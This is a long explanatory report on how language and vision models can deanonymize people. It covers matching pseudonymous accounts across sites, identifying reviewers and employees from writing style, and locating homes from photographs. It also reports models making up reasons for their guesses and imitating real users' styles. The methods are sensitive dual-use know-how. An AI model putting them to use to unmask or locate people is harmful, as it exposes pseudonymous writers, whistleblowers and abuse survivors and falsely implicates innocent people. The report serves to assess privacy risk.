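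The confidence scores in this experiment came from a tournament. A model compared two proposed matches at a time and picked the more plausible one, and after 15 rounds the program ranked all of them. At 99% precision, the tournament raised recall from 20.3% to 38.4%. It needs many proposed matches to compare, so it doesn't help someone looking for one person. A mass investigator therefore gets better results per target than a stalker would with the same models. In the film experiment, however, the tournament did worse than using a stronger model's own confidence ratings.

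### When most targets are not in the pool

For every result in the table, each person the method searched for had an account in the pool. Real investigators seldom know that this is true. Most people on LinkedIn have never posted on Hacker News, so any match found for them there would be wrong.

Lermen and colleagues give a formula for the effect. If s is the share of targets who have a match in the pool, then

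precision = sR / (sR + sW + (1 − s)F)

R is recall, W is the share of people in the pool whom the method links to the wrong account, and F is the share of people not in the pool for whom it still proposes a match. The top of the fraction counts correct matches and the bottom counts all matches.

Take invented rates of 50% for R, 2% for W and 1% for F, and let the investigator look for 100,000 people.

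| Share of targets in the pool | Correct matches | Wrong matches, target in the pool | Wrong matches, target absent | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25,000 | 1,000 | 500 | 94% |
| 1% | 500 | 20 | 990 | 33% |
| 0.1% | 50 | 2 | 999 | 5% |

The method is equally good in all three rows. When only one target in a thousand is in the pool, the method's 1% error rate applies to the 99,900 who are not, and false matches far outnumber the 50 correct ones. An investigator who acted on the whole list would attribute more than a thousand accounts to the wrong people.

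The remedy is to report only the surest matches. Lermen and colleagues calculated that, on the time-split Reddit accounts, a strict enough matcher would still have a recall of about 9% at 90% precision even if only one target in 10,000 had a match. They therefore conjecture that language models can pick out the few identifiable people among many unidentifiable ones.

That figure rests on very little data about errors. To reach 90% precision when matches are so rare, the matcher can falsely match no more than about one absent person in a million. The test included only 5,000 absent people. A single false match among them would have lowered the estimated precision to about 4%, so the 9% must come from a threshold that produced none. But even if the true rate were one in 5,000, a test of this size would have more than a one-in-three chance of producing no false matches. The test shows that a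 cautious matcher makes few mistakes, but it was too small to show that they are rare enough for a search in which almost nobody has a match.

Base rates therefore protect people most against trawling, such as a company trying to match pseudonymous accounts to millions of customer records. They give very little protection to an employee who criticises her firm online when the firm already knows that one of its 100 staff wrote the posts. In the LinkedIn experiment, recall at 90% precision was 82% with a pool of 100 candidates. The employer's task would be somewhat harder, because colleagues share an employer, often a city and sometimes a profession, the facts that separated the candidates in the experiment.

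### Whether pseudonyms still protect people

The evidence from Lermen and colleagues supports a narrower claim than their conclusion that pseudonymity "does not provide meaningful protection online". The people in the Hacker News tests had published the link between their account and their name, so they had no reason to be careful about what else they revealed. Even with that link deleted afterwards, their accounts don't represent those of people who are hiding their identity, who might never have named an employer.

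The researchers accept this, and say that their recall figures may be too high for ordinary pseudonymous users. They argue that the rate of false matches should still apply to those users, since a well-calibrated matcher should be no more likely to guess wrongly about one kind of profile than another. That is plausible if the matcher gives no answer when a profile contains little information. Precision, however, would fall in any search where many of the targets are absent.

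A reader raised the same objection under the team's forum post about the work, *Large-Scale Online Deanonymization with LLMs*, and someone replied that the team's test on redacted interviews with scientists came closest to a fair test. Some evidence also suggests that people adjust what they say to the risk. Among the Reddit users Du and colleagues scored, those who disclosed the most sensitive matters tended to give away fewer identifying details. Splitting one Reddit account in two avoids the problem of self-identified users but creates another, because people who keep a second account for private matters may discuss quite different things there.

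The claims about the whole internet are extrapolations. In the LinkedIn experiment, recall at 90% precision fell by about nine percentage points each time the pool grew tenfold. Extending that trend from 89,000 candidates gives 45% for a million and 27% for 100 million. For the time-split Reddit accounts, where the largest pool held 10,000, the same procedure gives about 35% for a million, and the researchers ask readers to allow large margins of error. The trend might not hold at that scale, since a pool of 100 million will contain many people who share every fact in a short summary. The extrapolation also assumes that every target is in the pool.

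The models may also have seen some of the accounts during training, so they could be remembering who a person is rather than working it out. Lermen and colleagues suspect that most training data includes Hacker News and Reddit but not LinkedIn profiles. They argue that memory alone would not explain why results improved when the models spent more effort on reasoning, and that memorised data is no less of a threat to the person concerned. The second argument is stronger, because longer reasoning could also help a model recall something.

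In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) separately tested how well models could identify people from memory. They had a model write 822 interviews based on facts about real people who had introduced themselves on Reddit and linked to web pages about themselves, and then they removed the names. With web search, the five best of 15 model configurations identified 47% to 48% of the people. Three models without web access identified between 15% and 28%. For two of those three, the researchers could also check whether the model, when given web access, had searched for the right name before any result showed it. When it had, it also identified the person without the web in about 80% of cases. When it had first found the name in the search results, it did so in only about a fifth to a quarter of cases.

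Memory therefore explains part of these models' success, but mainly with people about whom a good deal is already public. Someone whose name has appeared publicly only in a staff directory is at less risk from what a model has memorized, but at as much risk as anyone from a model that can find the directory.

The interviews are synthetic and much shorter than years of posts, so they don't replicate the Hacker News and Reddit experiments. They do independently support the earlier findings that a web-searching agent can get from a description to a name and that a model's confidence ratings often indicate which of its answers to trust. For six of the configurations, counting only the answers that the model rated as high-confidence raised precision from 18–45% to 89–97%. This did not work for every model. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 97% of the time when it rated its confidence "very high"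 but only 44% of the time when it rated it "high", and an investigator without a set of known answers could not discover the difference.

Wen and Li also looked at cases in which the search results included the right person but the model didn't select them. In 82% of these cases, it selected someone else. These errors affect people who may never have used the site and have no reason to suspect that anyone has linked them to it.

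Another independent test used searches by people who had not expected anyone to read them. In 2006 the internet company AOL released its users' search histories with a number in place of each name. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, discarded histories in which users had searched for their own names, then chose 40 long ones that kept returning to the same places, jobs or unusual interests. A web-searching agent proposed a specific person for some of these histories, and the researchers corroborated ten of the proposals from public evidence. In one case the agent combined searches about a specialised profession, local institutions and certain kinds of venue, and only one person in the public records fitted all of them.

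Nobody has confirmed the ten identities with the people themselves, and the researchers picked search histories rich in clues, so the one-in-four rate does not apply to AOL users in general. But these users had not linked their searches to their names or introduced themselves to anyone, and many presumably thought nobody would ever read what they typed. The test is therefore useful evidence against the objection that the method works only on people who do not mind being found.

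Cases outside research are harder to interpret. CyberScoop reported that Grok disclosed the legal name of a performer who had long used a pseudonym, but it is unclear whether Grok inferred the name or copied it from somewhere. The dossier agent that Paleka and colleagues tested did connect volunteers with their pseudonymous accounts, starting from their real names and using many more sources than a single forum.

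Daniel Paleka, who also worked on the matching experiments, stated the conclusion more carefully to CyberScoop than the paper does. He said the security model is broken for people who rely on nobody ever spending hours or days to find out who they are. That describes most pseudonymous users, who have taken no precautions beyond choosing a name, but not a dissident who has assumed from the start that a capable government is reading and leaves out their employer, town and hobbies. The experiments included no one like that, so they cannot show how well such precautions work.

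Joshua Swanson, another of the researchers, advised readers of a newsletter by wjamesau to open new accounts for truly sensitive questions. The film experiment supports this advice, since the method rarely linked accounts that had only one film in common. But the time-split experiment shows that a new account can be linked to the old one once its owner has used it for a few years to talk about the same job, city and hobbies.

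## Identifying authors by writing style

Stylometry identifies authors by measurable habits of writing, whatever the subject. A pseudonymous writer who carefully leaves out her employer, town and hobbies may still be identifiable by her style. Stylometry measures things that writers hardly notice themselves doing, such as how often they use function words like "the", "of" and "but", which punctuation marks they favour, and how long their sentences are. Function words are useful because every text is full of them and their frequency depends much less on the subject than that of a word like "hospital".

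### How stylometry compares texts

In 2002 the literary scholar John Burrows published Delta, a simple measure of the distance between two styles that researchers still use. The analyst first calculates how many standard deviations each writer is above or below the group's average on each feature. A standard deviation reflects how much writers usually differ on that feature. Delta is the average gap between two writers across all the features. The following invented example has two suspects and only three features, though a real analysis might use 150.

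| Feature | Group average | Standard deviation | Unsigned text | Ann | Ben |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the" per 1,000 words | 60 | 10 | 70 | 65 | 50 |
| Semicolons per 1,000 words | 4 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Words per sentence | 20 | 5 | 25 | 20 | 25 |

The unsigned text's use of "the" is 1 standard deviation above average and Ann's is 0.5 above, so the gap is 0.5. Her other gaps are 0.5 and 1, and the average of the three gives her a Delta of 0.67. Ben's gaps are 2, 2.5 and 0, which give him a Delta of 1.5, so the text is closer to Ann's writing. The method always finds a closest suspect, even when none of the suspects wrote the text.

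The best-known use of stylometry concerns *The Federalist*, 85 essays that Alexander Hamilton, James Madison and John Jay published in 1787 and 1788 under the name Publius. Hamilton and Madison both claimed to have written 12 of them. The statisticians Frederick Mosteller and David Wallace studied the dispute in *Inference and Disputed Authorship* (1964). The word "upon" helped distinguish the two men, since Hamilton used it about three times per 1,000 words and Madison about once per 6,000. Sentence length didn't help, because both averaged about 35 words.

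Suppose a disputed essay of 2,000 words contains no "upon". Assuming each use is independent of the others, the chance of this is e^−6, or 0.25%, if Hamilton wrote the essay and e^−0.33, or 72%, if Madison did. The absence therefore favours Madison by nearly 300 to 1. Words tend to cluster, so Mosteller and Wallace preferred a model that allows for this and gives more cautious odds. After combining the evidence of 30 words, they concluded that Madison had very probably written all 12 disputed essays. Their conditions were unusually good: they had two candidates, plenty of signed writing by each, and a shared subject, so differences in topic could not be mistaken for differences in style.

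Arvind Narayanan and colleagues tested the method on a far larger scale in *On the Feasibility of Internet-Scale Author Identification* (2012), with about 100,000 blogs as candidates. Their program's first guess was right in just over 20% of cases, and the right author was among its first 20 guesses in about 35%. Allowing the program to give no answer raised precision from 20% to over 80% but roughly halved recall.

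All of this work required a collection of signed writing, a list of suspects that included the real author, and someone able to program the comparison and interpret it. When the *Sunday Times* investigated in 2013 whether J. K. Rowling had written a crime novel under the name Robert Galbraith, it already had a tip, so the experts it consulted only had to compare the book with novels by Rowling and a few other writers. A researcher who wanted to know who had rejected his paper had no such tip and would have had to collect writing by everyone in his field. Few were angry enough to do that much work.

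### Piper's test

In *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*, the journalist Kelsey Piper (2026) reported in April that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 named her as the most likely author when she pasted in 125 words of an unpublished column about a Ukrainian television comedy. It also named her from a school progress report, a film review, about 500 words of a fantasy novel and a college application essay she had written 15 years earlier. She had turned off the features that could have revealed her identity to the model, and a friend got the same answer on his own computer. ChatGPT and Gemini mostly guessed other well-known writers.

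Claude did not identify friends of Piper's who had published little under their real names, but its wrong guesses included other people in their social circle. When given one friend's remarks from a private chat group, it guessed two other members of the group, including Piper. It attributed another friend's writing to a third friend. Piper's explanation is that people pick up habits of style from those they spend time with.

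One reader of Piper's article failed to reproduce the result and kept getting other bloggers' names. After deleting a list of favourite writers from their saved preferences, the reader got Piper's name every time. Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini all identified another blogger from each of three short unpublished samples of his writing, but none identified him from his 2003 college application drafts. Another tester had four successes and four failures, and thought the successes owed more to subject than to style. Techdirt's *The Risks Of Anonymity In The Age Of Generative AI* called such reports anecdotal. They probably overstate the success rate, since people whom Claude fails to identify have less reason to write about it.

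### The single-text study

In November, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) reported a controlled test in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*. They gave each model one text at a time and asked for the author's name, supporting evidence and a confidence level. The models had no web access, no list of candidates and no writing samples to compare. To make sure the models had not already seen the texts with their authors' names, the researchers used 18,677 texts that had either never been public or appeared after the models' training data ended.

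The largest group was 15,136 anonymous reviews that 3,342 researchers wrote for ICML 2020, a leading machine-learning conference. A team member who had been a programme co-chair of the conference ran that experiment alone so that his colleagues never saw the reviews. The table gives the share of texts for which each model named the right person or, for Reddit, the right username.

| Texts | Number | Claude Fable 5.2 | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6.1 Sol |
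|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICML 2020 reviews | 15,136 | 55% | 49% | 22% |
| Private reviews by six volunteers | 398 | 56% | 41% | 9% |
| New papers on language processing (any author) | 120 | 46% | 35% | 23% |
| New short stories and novel excerpts | 206 | 32% | 20% | 23% |
| New Reddit comments | 1,258 | 31% | 17% | 5% |
| New signed reviews from journals | 1,559 | 21% | 15% | 13% |

Anthropic released Fable 5.2 less than two months after Opus 5.5, and it nearly doubled the identification rate on Reddit. These rates are shares of texts, so people who write more count for more. Fable 5.2 identified 26% of the 860 Reddit users at least once. It also did better on longer stories, naming the author of 14% of those under 500 words and 43% of those over 4,000.

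Recognition depended most on how much a person had already published. Fable 5.2 recognised 2% of comments by Reddit users with no activity in the same forum during an earlier 12-month period, and 69% of comments by those with more than 500 posts and comments. It named the writer of 4% of stories by people without a profile on Goodreads, a book-rating site, and of every story by people with more than 10,000 ratings there. This agrees with what Piper found when she tested her friends. The models' ratings of how familiar they are with a person's name also predict fairly well whether they can recognise that person's writing. When Desai and colleagues asked Fable 5.2 to rate its familiarity with each ICML reviewer's name, it had identified 76% of the reviews by people in its top category and none by people in its lowest.

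Its stated confidence also helped indicate which answers were correct. On the public texts, it gave a confidence of at least 25% for a quarter of its answers, and 87% of those were correct. Anyone who acted only on those answers would have correctly attributed about 22% of the texts, without drawing up a list of suspects. The experiments on human authors cost roughly $2,700 in all, or a few cents per guess.

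### Looking authors up instead of remembering them

A model can recognise a writer from memory only if its training data included their work. *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) tested an alternative in February, using an AI agent that finds possible authors of a news article, gathers samples of their work and compares them with the article. The agent measures features such as word length, variety of vocabulary, sentence length and punctuation, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 language model weighs the results.

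When the agent had to find candidate authors on the web, it never identified the right one, and its list of 20 candidates included the right author only 1.2% of the time. With a database of journalists' earlier articles, prepared in advance, the list included the right author 78% of the time, but the agent's first choice was right for only 7.8% of articles.

The agent did much better at deciding whether one particular journalist had written an article. Zhang and Zhang measured this with the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. With 500 samples of the journalist's work, the agent scored 0.827, while a comparison of embeddings scored 0.5. With ten journalists to choose from, the agent's score fell to 0.363. These figures may be low by current standards, since GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025 and newspaper editors remove individual habits. *Author Representation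 Strategies for Zero-Shot Authorship Attribution* (2026) found that weaker, open-source models were ineffective when given only a list of names, and that writing samples or descriptions of each author's style helped but did not make them reliable.

### Style, subject matter or fame

A model can name the correct author without recognising the writing style. It may infer the author from the subject matter, or it may name certain prominent writers so often that it is sometimes right by chance.

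Desai and colleagues tested how often a model could identify a paper's authors from its subject matter alone. They gave Opus 5.5 only five keywords for each of 34 new papers and asked it to name two researchers who work on the topic. At least one of the two was an author for 12% of the papers. This rose to 53% when the model had the title and abstract, and to 76% when it had the full text and was asked who wrote it. Not all of the last increase is due to style, because a full paper also contains far more about the subject and often cites its authors' earlier work.

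Reviews make a better test because reviewers do not choose the topic. Opus 5.5 identified 2% of reviewers from the title and abstract of the paper under review, and 28% from the review itself. Even in reviews, style and knowledge are hard to separate. One reviewer for *Nature Sustainability* mentioned being "primarily a wellbeing researcher", which narrows the list of candidates regardless of writing style.

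Gloire and Mitra (2026), in *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review*, also tried to isolate subject matter. They gave models a title, an abstract and five possible authors from the same field. The best model chose correctly 42% of the time, against 20% for random guessing. Human researchers scored 11%, which is worse than chance and makes them a strange baseline. The models did much better when the other four candidates came from unrelated fields, so they were using the subject. They may also have used style, since an abstract is a sample of its author's prose.

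When Zhang and Zhang's agent ignored subject matter and used only sentence length, punctuation and similar counts, its F1 score for a single suspect was 0.62, better than the embeddings but far below its score without that restriction. When Desai and colleagues had a model reword texts to disguise their style, Opus 5.5's accuracy fell from 41% to about 16% on the volunteers' private reviews, but only from 35% to 31% on papers. Opus 5.5 therefore seems to rely a good deal on style to identify who wrote a review, but almost entirely on content to identify who wrote a paper.

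*Attribution Bias in Large Language Models* (Berman, Chang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 11 models could identify who had said or written thousands of quotations. Accuracy rose steadily with the author's fame, and among equally famous authors, the models identified white men most often. The quotations may be in the training data word for word, so this tests memory more than recognition of style, but it suggests that some groups of writers may be easier to expose than others.

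A habit of naming famous people cannot explain the ICML result. The average reviewer there wrote between four and five of the 15,136 reviews, so a model that always gave the same name would almost never be right. Such a habit could explain part of Piper's result. One of her readers suggested that Claude's training data included her earlier attempts to make chatbots guess authors, and that it had learned to try her name first. Testing this would require giving Claude many passages by writers whose work resembles Piper's and counting how often it wrongly named her. Her own experiment was a very small version of this test, and Claude attributed a friend's words to her.

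### Why a model's reasons are poor evidence

A model that names an author will also give reasons. Piper found many of them absurd. Claude justified one guess by claiming that effective altruists, whose movement she has written about, famously love the film she had reviewed. She thinks the models detect patterns they cannot describe and then make up reasoning to fit the answer.

Zhang and Zhang similarly found that when GPT-4.1 compared two articles without measurements, it consistently reported that their styles differed significantly, even when both were in the same formal newspaper prose.

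The explanations that Desai and colleagues collected look more credible. Google's Gemini 4 Argon, one of the models that had written the explanations, used web searches to check the outside facts in a sample of them and found 96% of the assessable claims supported. A model asked again about the same text also usually cited the same evidence. But a statement about an author can be true and consistently cited without being what led the model to the name. Researchers can test whether a feature mattered by changing it and seeing whether the answer changes. Desai and colleagues did this in another part of their study, where models judged whether a human or an AI had written a text. Opus 5.5 sometimes argued that a text must be human because a date in it was too early for AI. But when the researchers changed every year in 190 documents to 2026, at most four of its verdicts on who wrote the prose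 changed, no more than when they ran the same test twice.

An employer or editor who receives a suspected author's name with two pages of reasons should give it no more weight than a name with a confidence score. The reasons may suggest things to check, such as whether the suspect really worked on a subject they mention.

### Peer reviewers and authors

Scientific journals and conferences hide reviewers' names so that a junior researcher can criticise a senior one's paper without fear. Many also hide the authors' names from the reviewers. A leak showed why reviewers' anonymity matters. During the reviewing for ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, a software flaw exposed the people behind more than 10,000 submissions, about 45% of the total. Wang and Luo (2026) write in *ECHO* that reports of harassment, intimidation and attempted bribery of reviewers followed.

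A model can sometimes identify a reviewer from the text of a review, without any leak. Fable 5.2 named the writers of 55% of the ICML reviews and 78% of signed reviews from the *Nature* family of journals, whose reviewers tend to be prominent. Some reviewers are easier to identify because they tell authors to cite the reviewer's work. Fable 5.2 named 80% of the 106 journal reviewers who cited themselves and 17% of the other 1,453.

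Wang and Luo showed that reviewers can be identified even if they are not well known. Large conferences require people who submit papers to review other submissions, so a reviewer's own paper is often in the same public collection, with the authors' names removed but their replies to criticism included. Wang and Luo's program compares a review with each of these papers for similar expertise and, with technical terms masked, for similar writing style. It picked the reviewer's own paper from a median of 414 in the same area for 35% of reviews, or 56% with a stronger language model. A match leads to a paper's list of authors, not to one person. The test used 298 reviews from a platform where reviewers sign their names, so none of them had tried to hide their identity.

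An author upset by a review may identify the reviewer more reliably than these rates suggest, because he can often think of a few likely reviewers and check the model's answer against them.

Authors' anonymity was weak even before chatbots. Desai and colleagues cite a 2003 study that identified 40% to 45% of authors from their citations alone, and later work that reached 73% using both text and references. Those methods required someone to assemble a database and train a program, but a curious reviewer can now paste an abstract into a chatbot and ask who wrote it. Journals and conferences hide authors' names to protect unknown authors from a bias towards famous ones. If reviewers can still recognise famous authors, that bias can return even if the other authors remain anonymous.

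### Employees and whistleblowers

No one has measured how often a model can identify the author of an anonymous employer review. Piper predicts that within a year or two, companies will be able to paste in a detailed review from the employer-review site Glassdoor and learn who wrote it. The November results are more reassuring than this prediction for most employees, because they have published little and Glassdoor reviews are short.

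But an employer doesn't have to rely on what a model has memorised. It has a list of staff and years of their emails, which is what stylometry needs, and a language model can now supply the technical skill. The writer's main remaining protection is that the match may be wrong. Suppose a comparison correctly matches the true writer 80% of the time and wrongly matches 5% of everyone else. In a firm of 100 people, it would flag about five innocent employees and probably the right one. If the writer has already left the firm, everyone flagged is innocent.

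Whistleblowers are in a similar position with more at stake, and no one has measured how often they can be identified by style either. The information they disclose usually limits the suspects to people who knew it, so an analyst may only have to compare the writing of a handful of colleagues. A long complaint gives the analyst more to work with than a Glassdoor review does, but one written in the flat language of an official report may contain few personal habits.

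### What happens to the person named

In 2018 the *New York Times* printed an unsigned attack on President Trump by a member of his administration. Amateur analysts noticed the rare word "lodestar", which Vice President Mike Pence had used in several speeches, and many named him as the author. His office had to publicly deny that he wrote it. Two years later Miles Taylor, an official at the Department of Homeland Security, said he had written it.

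A vice president can survive a false rumour of this kind, but a junior employee might lose a job over one and never learn why. Innocence is also hard to prove. Techdirt describes how the same newspaper argued in 2026 that the British computer scientist Adam Back had created Bitcoin under the name Satoshi Nakamoto, basing its case partly on vocabulary, hyphenation and British spelling. The reporter had found no satisfactory answer using computerised stylometry. Back denies the claim, but he has few ways to show that he did not write Nakamoto's texts.

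Models make it easy to produce such mistakes in bulk. Because the researchers asked for a best guess every time, about two thirds of Fable 5.2's answers on the public texts named the wrong person. It rarely reported much confidence in these wrong answers, but that safeguard depends on the model. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a cheap open model, reported at least 25% confidence in 72% of its answers, and only 7% of those were right.

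The wrong name is often plausible, as when Claude attributed a friend's remarks to Piper. A commenter on the Techdirt article, who had read the site for more than 15 years, gave Claude one of his own comments, and Claude named the site's founder, Mike Masnick, as the author. An accusation is easier to believe against someone with the right circle and interests than against a stranger, and it tends to fall on whoever in that circle has published the most.

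Someone could also cause a false attribution deliberately by imitating another person's style. Desai and colleagues had Opus 5.5 imitate Reddit users, given only their usernames and a forum, then asked it who had written the imitations. Among the accounts that it was very familiar with and had recognised from real comments, it attributed at least one of two forgeries to the target in 45% of cases.

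## Finding places and faces in photographs

A phone normally stores metadata in each photograph's file, including the date, camera model and coordinates. This can immediately reveal a hiding place. In December 2012 the magazine *Vice* published a picture of the software entrepreneur John McAfee, who was avoiding the Belizean police, and left in the coordinates, which showed he was in Guatemala. Privacy guides therefore told people to delete the metadata, and most large social networks now remove it from the copies they publish.

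That seemed to be enough, because few people could work out a location from the picture alone. One of them is Casapu, a master's student and the world champion of GeoGuessr, an online game in which players see a street scene and mark its position on a map. According to Georgia Tech, he placed one road in Galicia, in north-western Spain, partly because its signposts were flat and wide, as they often are in Spain but not in Portugal. He starts with things that stay the same across a country, such as electricity poles, then looks at vegetation, landscape and buildings.

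Galicia covers nearly 30,000 square kilometres. To find the exact spot, an investigator would still have to compare the bends in the road and the shape of the hills with satellite images, which could take hours. At the $72 an hour that private investigators charged in the dossier study, three hours would cost $216, far more than a stranger would pay to locate most people's holiday pictures.

### How a program places a photograph

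One automated approach sorts photographs into map cells. PlaNet, which Google researchers published in 2016, divides the world into about 26,000 cells, small where people take many pictures and large where they take few. It was trained on millions of photographs with known coordinates. For a new picture, it gives each cell a probability, perhaps 40% for one in Galicia and 25% for one in northern Portugal, and picks the most likely one. If that cell is 80 kilometres wide, its centre can be tens of kilometres from where the picture was taken, even when the choice is correct.

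A retrieval program turns the photograph into an embedding and finds the images with the most similar embeddings in a collection with known locations. If seven of the ten closest images come from the same valley, it predicts that valley. *Object-Level Explanations for Image Geolocation Models* (2026) recounts that early systems such as IM2GPS compared hand-designed features, while later ones learned their own. Retrieval can be accurate to a few metres when the collection contains an image of the same building from a similar angle, but it can't identify a place that isn't in the collection.

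A vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, works more like Casapu. It describes the clues, proposes places that fit them and, if it has web access, searches for evidence. The Chinese news outlet The Paper (2026) tested several such models in *AI地理定位能力已超人类？*. ChatGPT identified a pier in a seaside photograph from Chile, then found a 2023 government decree that mentioned a pier, a promenade and a boathouse at Porvenir Bay. Google's Gemini began with a lens-shaped cloud, which forms when strong, moist winds cross mountains.

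### How researchers measure accuracy

The usual measure is the share of guesses that fall within 1, 25, 200 and 750 kilometres of where the photograph was taken, which correspond roughly to the right street, city, region and country. Suppose a program's errors on five photographs are 0.4, 12, 150, 600 and 9,000 kilometres. Its shares are 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%, and its median error is 150 kilometres. The median doesn't depend on how far off the worst guess is, so it can be low even if the program sometimes guesses the wrong continent.

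*SpotAgent* (2026) lists results for several older methods on Im2GPS3k, a standard set of about 3,000 Flickr photographs. The three below are a plain nearest-neighbour search from 2017, Stanford's PIGEON system, and Img2Loc, which passes the coordinates of similar photographs to a vision-language model.

| Method | Within 1 km | Within 25 km | Within 200 km | Within 750 km |
|---|---|---|---|---|
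| Nearest neighbours | 7.2% | 19.4% | 26.9% | 38.9% |
| PIGEON | 11.3% | 36.7% | 53.8% | 72.4% |
| Img2Loc | 15.3% | 39.8% | 53.6% | 69.7% |

*PIGEON* (2023) combined the older approaches by choosing a map cell and then refining the guess by comparing the picture with reference images. On street-view images, it won all six matches against a leading GeoGuessr professional. It was still a research system, and few people outside a laboratory could have run anything like it.

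That changed in April 2025, when OpenAI released o3 to ChatGPT subscribers. The model could crop and enlarge parts of a picture while it reasoned, and users began giving it pictures of restaurant interiors and street corners as location puzzles. The Map Room's *AI Chatbots and Geolocation* (2025) mentions reports from that month of ChatGPT's "scary" ability, but contrasts them with a less impressive result from Bellingcat, a group that investigates wars and crimes using public evidence. Bellingcat gave 25 travel photographs to 20 models. A few ChatGPT models did slightly better than Google Lens, an ordinary reverse image search, and the rest did worse. Bellingcat's founder, Eliot Higgins, still thought the models had improved dramatically since 2023. Willison (2025) quotes him comparing the change to swapping a hand whisk for an electric one, since the cook still has to check the result.

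### The 2026 tests

The largest recent test is Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026). The company tested its own models and some open ones on 6,000 Flickr photographs from every continent, after removing pictures that nobody could place, such as close-ups. The models had no search tools or metadata. The news outlet *The Paper* used only ten photographs from colleagues' phones, each from a different country, and let models with web search use it.

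| Images | Model | Median error | Within 1 km |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6,000 Flickr photographs | Claude Mythos Preview | 37 km | 23.7% |
| | Claude Mythos 5 | 47 km | 23.1% |
| | Claude Opus 5 | 181 km | 18.0% |
| | Claude Sonnet 5 | 384 km | 9.9% |
| | Kimi K3 (open weights) | 385 km | 16.7% |
| 10 phone photographs | ChatGPT, free version | 0.39 km | 6 of 10 |
| | Gemini, free version | 259 km | not reported |
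| | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 420 km | not reported |

For comparison, the top 0.01% of GeoGuessr players have a median error of 151 kilometres. Anthropic concluded that the best models are approaching superhuman ability on outdoor photographs. But the players' figure comes from street-view images, where they could turn around and move along the road. The models saw single still photographs from Flickr, and nobody has tested the players on that set of 6,000. The comparison supports the claim that a strong model can do in bulk roughly what very few people can do at all, but it doesn't show which is better.

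The models might also have seen these public photographs, with their coordinates, during training. Anthropic checked this with pictures taken after the models' training data ended and got a similar distribution of results. Bellingcat avoided the problem by using photographs that had never been online. *Can LLMs Supercharge Geolocations?* (Postma and Ramalho, 2026) reports that several models placed at least 10 of Bellingcat's 52 pictures (19%) within a kilometre, and that the best placed more than half within 25 kilometres. Claude Opus, Claude Fable and Gemini 4 Argon did best. The 19% figure is close to the best results on Flickr, though Bellingcat had deliberately chosen difficult pictures.

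ChatGPT's median error of 0.39 kilometres looks far better than any of these, but it comes from only ten photographs. Gemini and DeepSeek each placed five of the ten within 25 kilometres. The median of ten errors is halfway between the fifth and sixth smallest, so one more guess within that distance would have cut either model's median from hundreds of kilometres to 25 or less. ChatGPT missed by more than 25 kilometres on three of the ten. The test was run only once, and the paper warns that chance may have affected the results.

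Bellingcat also criticized the usual scoring method. GeoGuessr awards up to 5,000 points, and by the formula PIGEON's developers worked out, a guess 500 metres away earns about 4,998 and one 5 kilometres away about 4,983. That difference in distance matters a great deal to an investigator, so Postma and Ramalho added a logarithmic score, in which reducing the error from 5 kilometres to 500 metres counts as much as reducing it from 500 kilometres to 50. None of the models came close to perfect at finding the exact spot.

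Anthropic did not publish a cost per photograph. The Paper used free versions of ChatGPT and Gemini, so checking a picture cost nothing and took only the time to upload it. For bulk use, the best guide is the roughly one cent per image that Carlini and colleagues paid for their search of web pictures in 2025. Even at ten cents per photograph, including searches, a person could check 2,000 photographs for $200, less than the $216 cost of three hours of an investigator's time.

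### Landmarks, streets and private homes

Holiday photographs are the easiest to place, because thousands of other people have photographed the same sights. Clubic's *90% du temps, une photo de vacances suffit à trahir votre position* (2026) reports a study in which two models correctly identified the city and country of travel pictures more than 90% of the time. A fraudster could use the location to send a tourist a convincing message about a hotel booking. For most travellers, though, the city isn't much of a secret, and they often name it in the caption.

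A home address is more sensitive, but a guess within a kilometre does not identify one. In a city with 10,000 inhabitants per square kilometre, a circle with a one-kilometre radius contains about 31,000 people. An investigator who already knows a name needs much less information from the photograph. If a property register lists a dozen owners called Susan Clark, a picture of the view from her balcony may be enough to show which one she is.

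Indoor photographs used to be even harder to locate, because a kitchen has no road signs or hillsides. Raven, a tool formerly called GeoSpy that the American company Graylark Technologies sells to the police, now matches photographs of rooms to particular homes. Cox (2026), in *AI Company Lets Cops Pinpoint Specific Houses*, writes that the tool is clearly using data from sites such as Airbnb and the property listings site Zillow. According to TechSpot's *Police are using AI to locate homes from a single interior photo* (2026), even a picture of a washing machine can be enough to identify a home.

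If Raven works by retrieval, as this suggests, it can find only homes whose interiors are already in its collection. A woman who has left a violent partner might be found through a picture of her new kitchen if the landlord advertised it three years earlier, even if she never saw the listing. A family whose house has not been on the market since before online listings would be much harder to find. Most of what is publicly known about Raven's ability comes from the company's own demonstrations. Anthropic's conclusions concern outdoor photographs, so its error rates cannot be applied to rooms.

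The best-documented police use is a trial in Florida. 404 Media's *Cops Are Buying ‘GeoSpy’, an AI That Geolocates Photos in Seconds* cites internal emails showing that the Miami-Dade Sheriff's Office and the Los Angeles Police Department bought access to GeoSpy for criminal investigations. The Miami-Dade cybercrime bureau was piloting it and wrote that early tests showed "promise for developing investigative leads". The sheriff's office has since called its use limited and exploratory, according to *La police utilise l'IA pour localiser des logements*. The emails do not document a solved case. Graylark describes successful investigations on its website but does not name the agencies involved.

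A tool like this could help the police find an abused child from the room in the background of a picture, or equally find people who have harmed nobody. 404 Media's *LAPD Eyes GeoSpy, an AI Tool That Can Geolocate Photos in Seconds* reports that GeoSpy's founder shared a video showing how the tool could be used in relation to undocumented immigrants in Los Angeles.

### Where photo location fails

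A picture of a bare road or an empty beach may contain too little information for anyone to place it. *Where on Earth?* (2025) tested 13 models that could search the web and found that neither searching nor longer reasoning reliably improved their answers when visual clues were scarce. Fact-checkers at The Paper suggest one reason is that a model that starts with the wrong place can keep collecting material that seems to support it.

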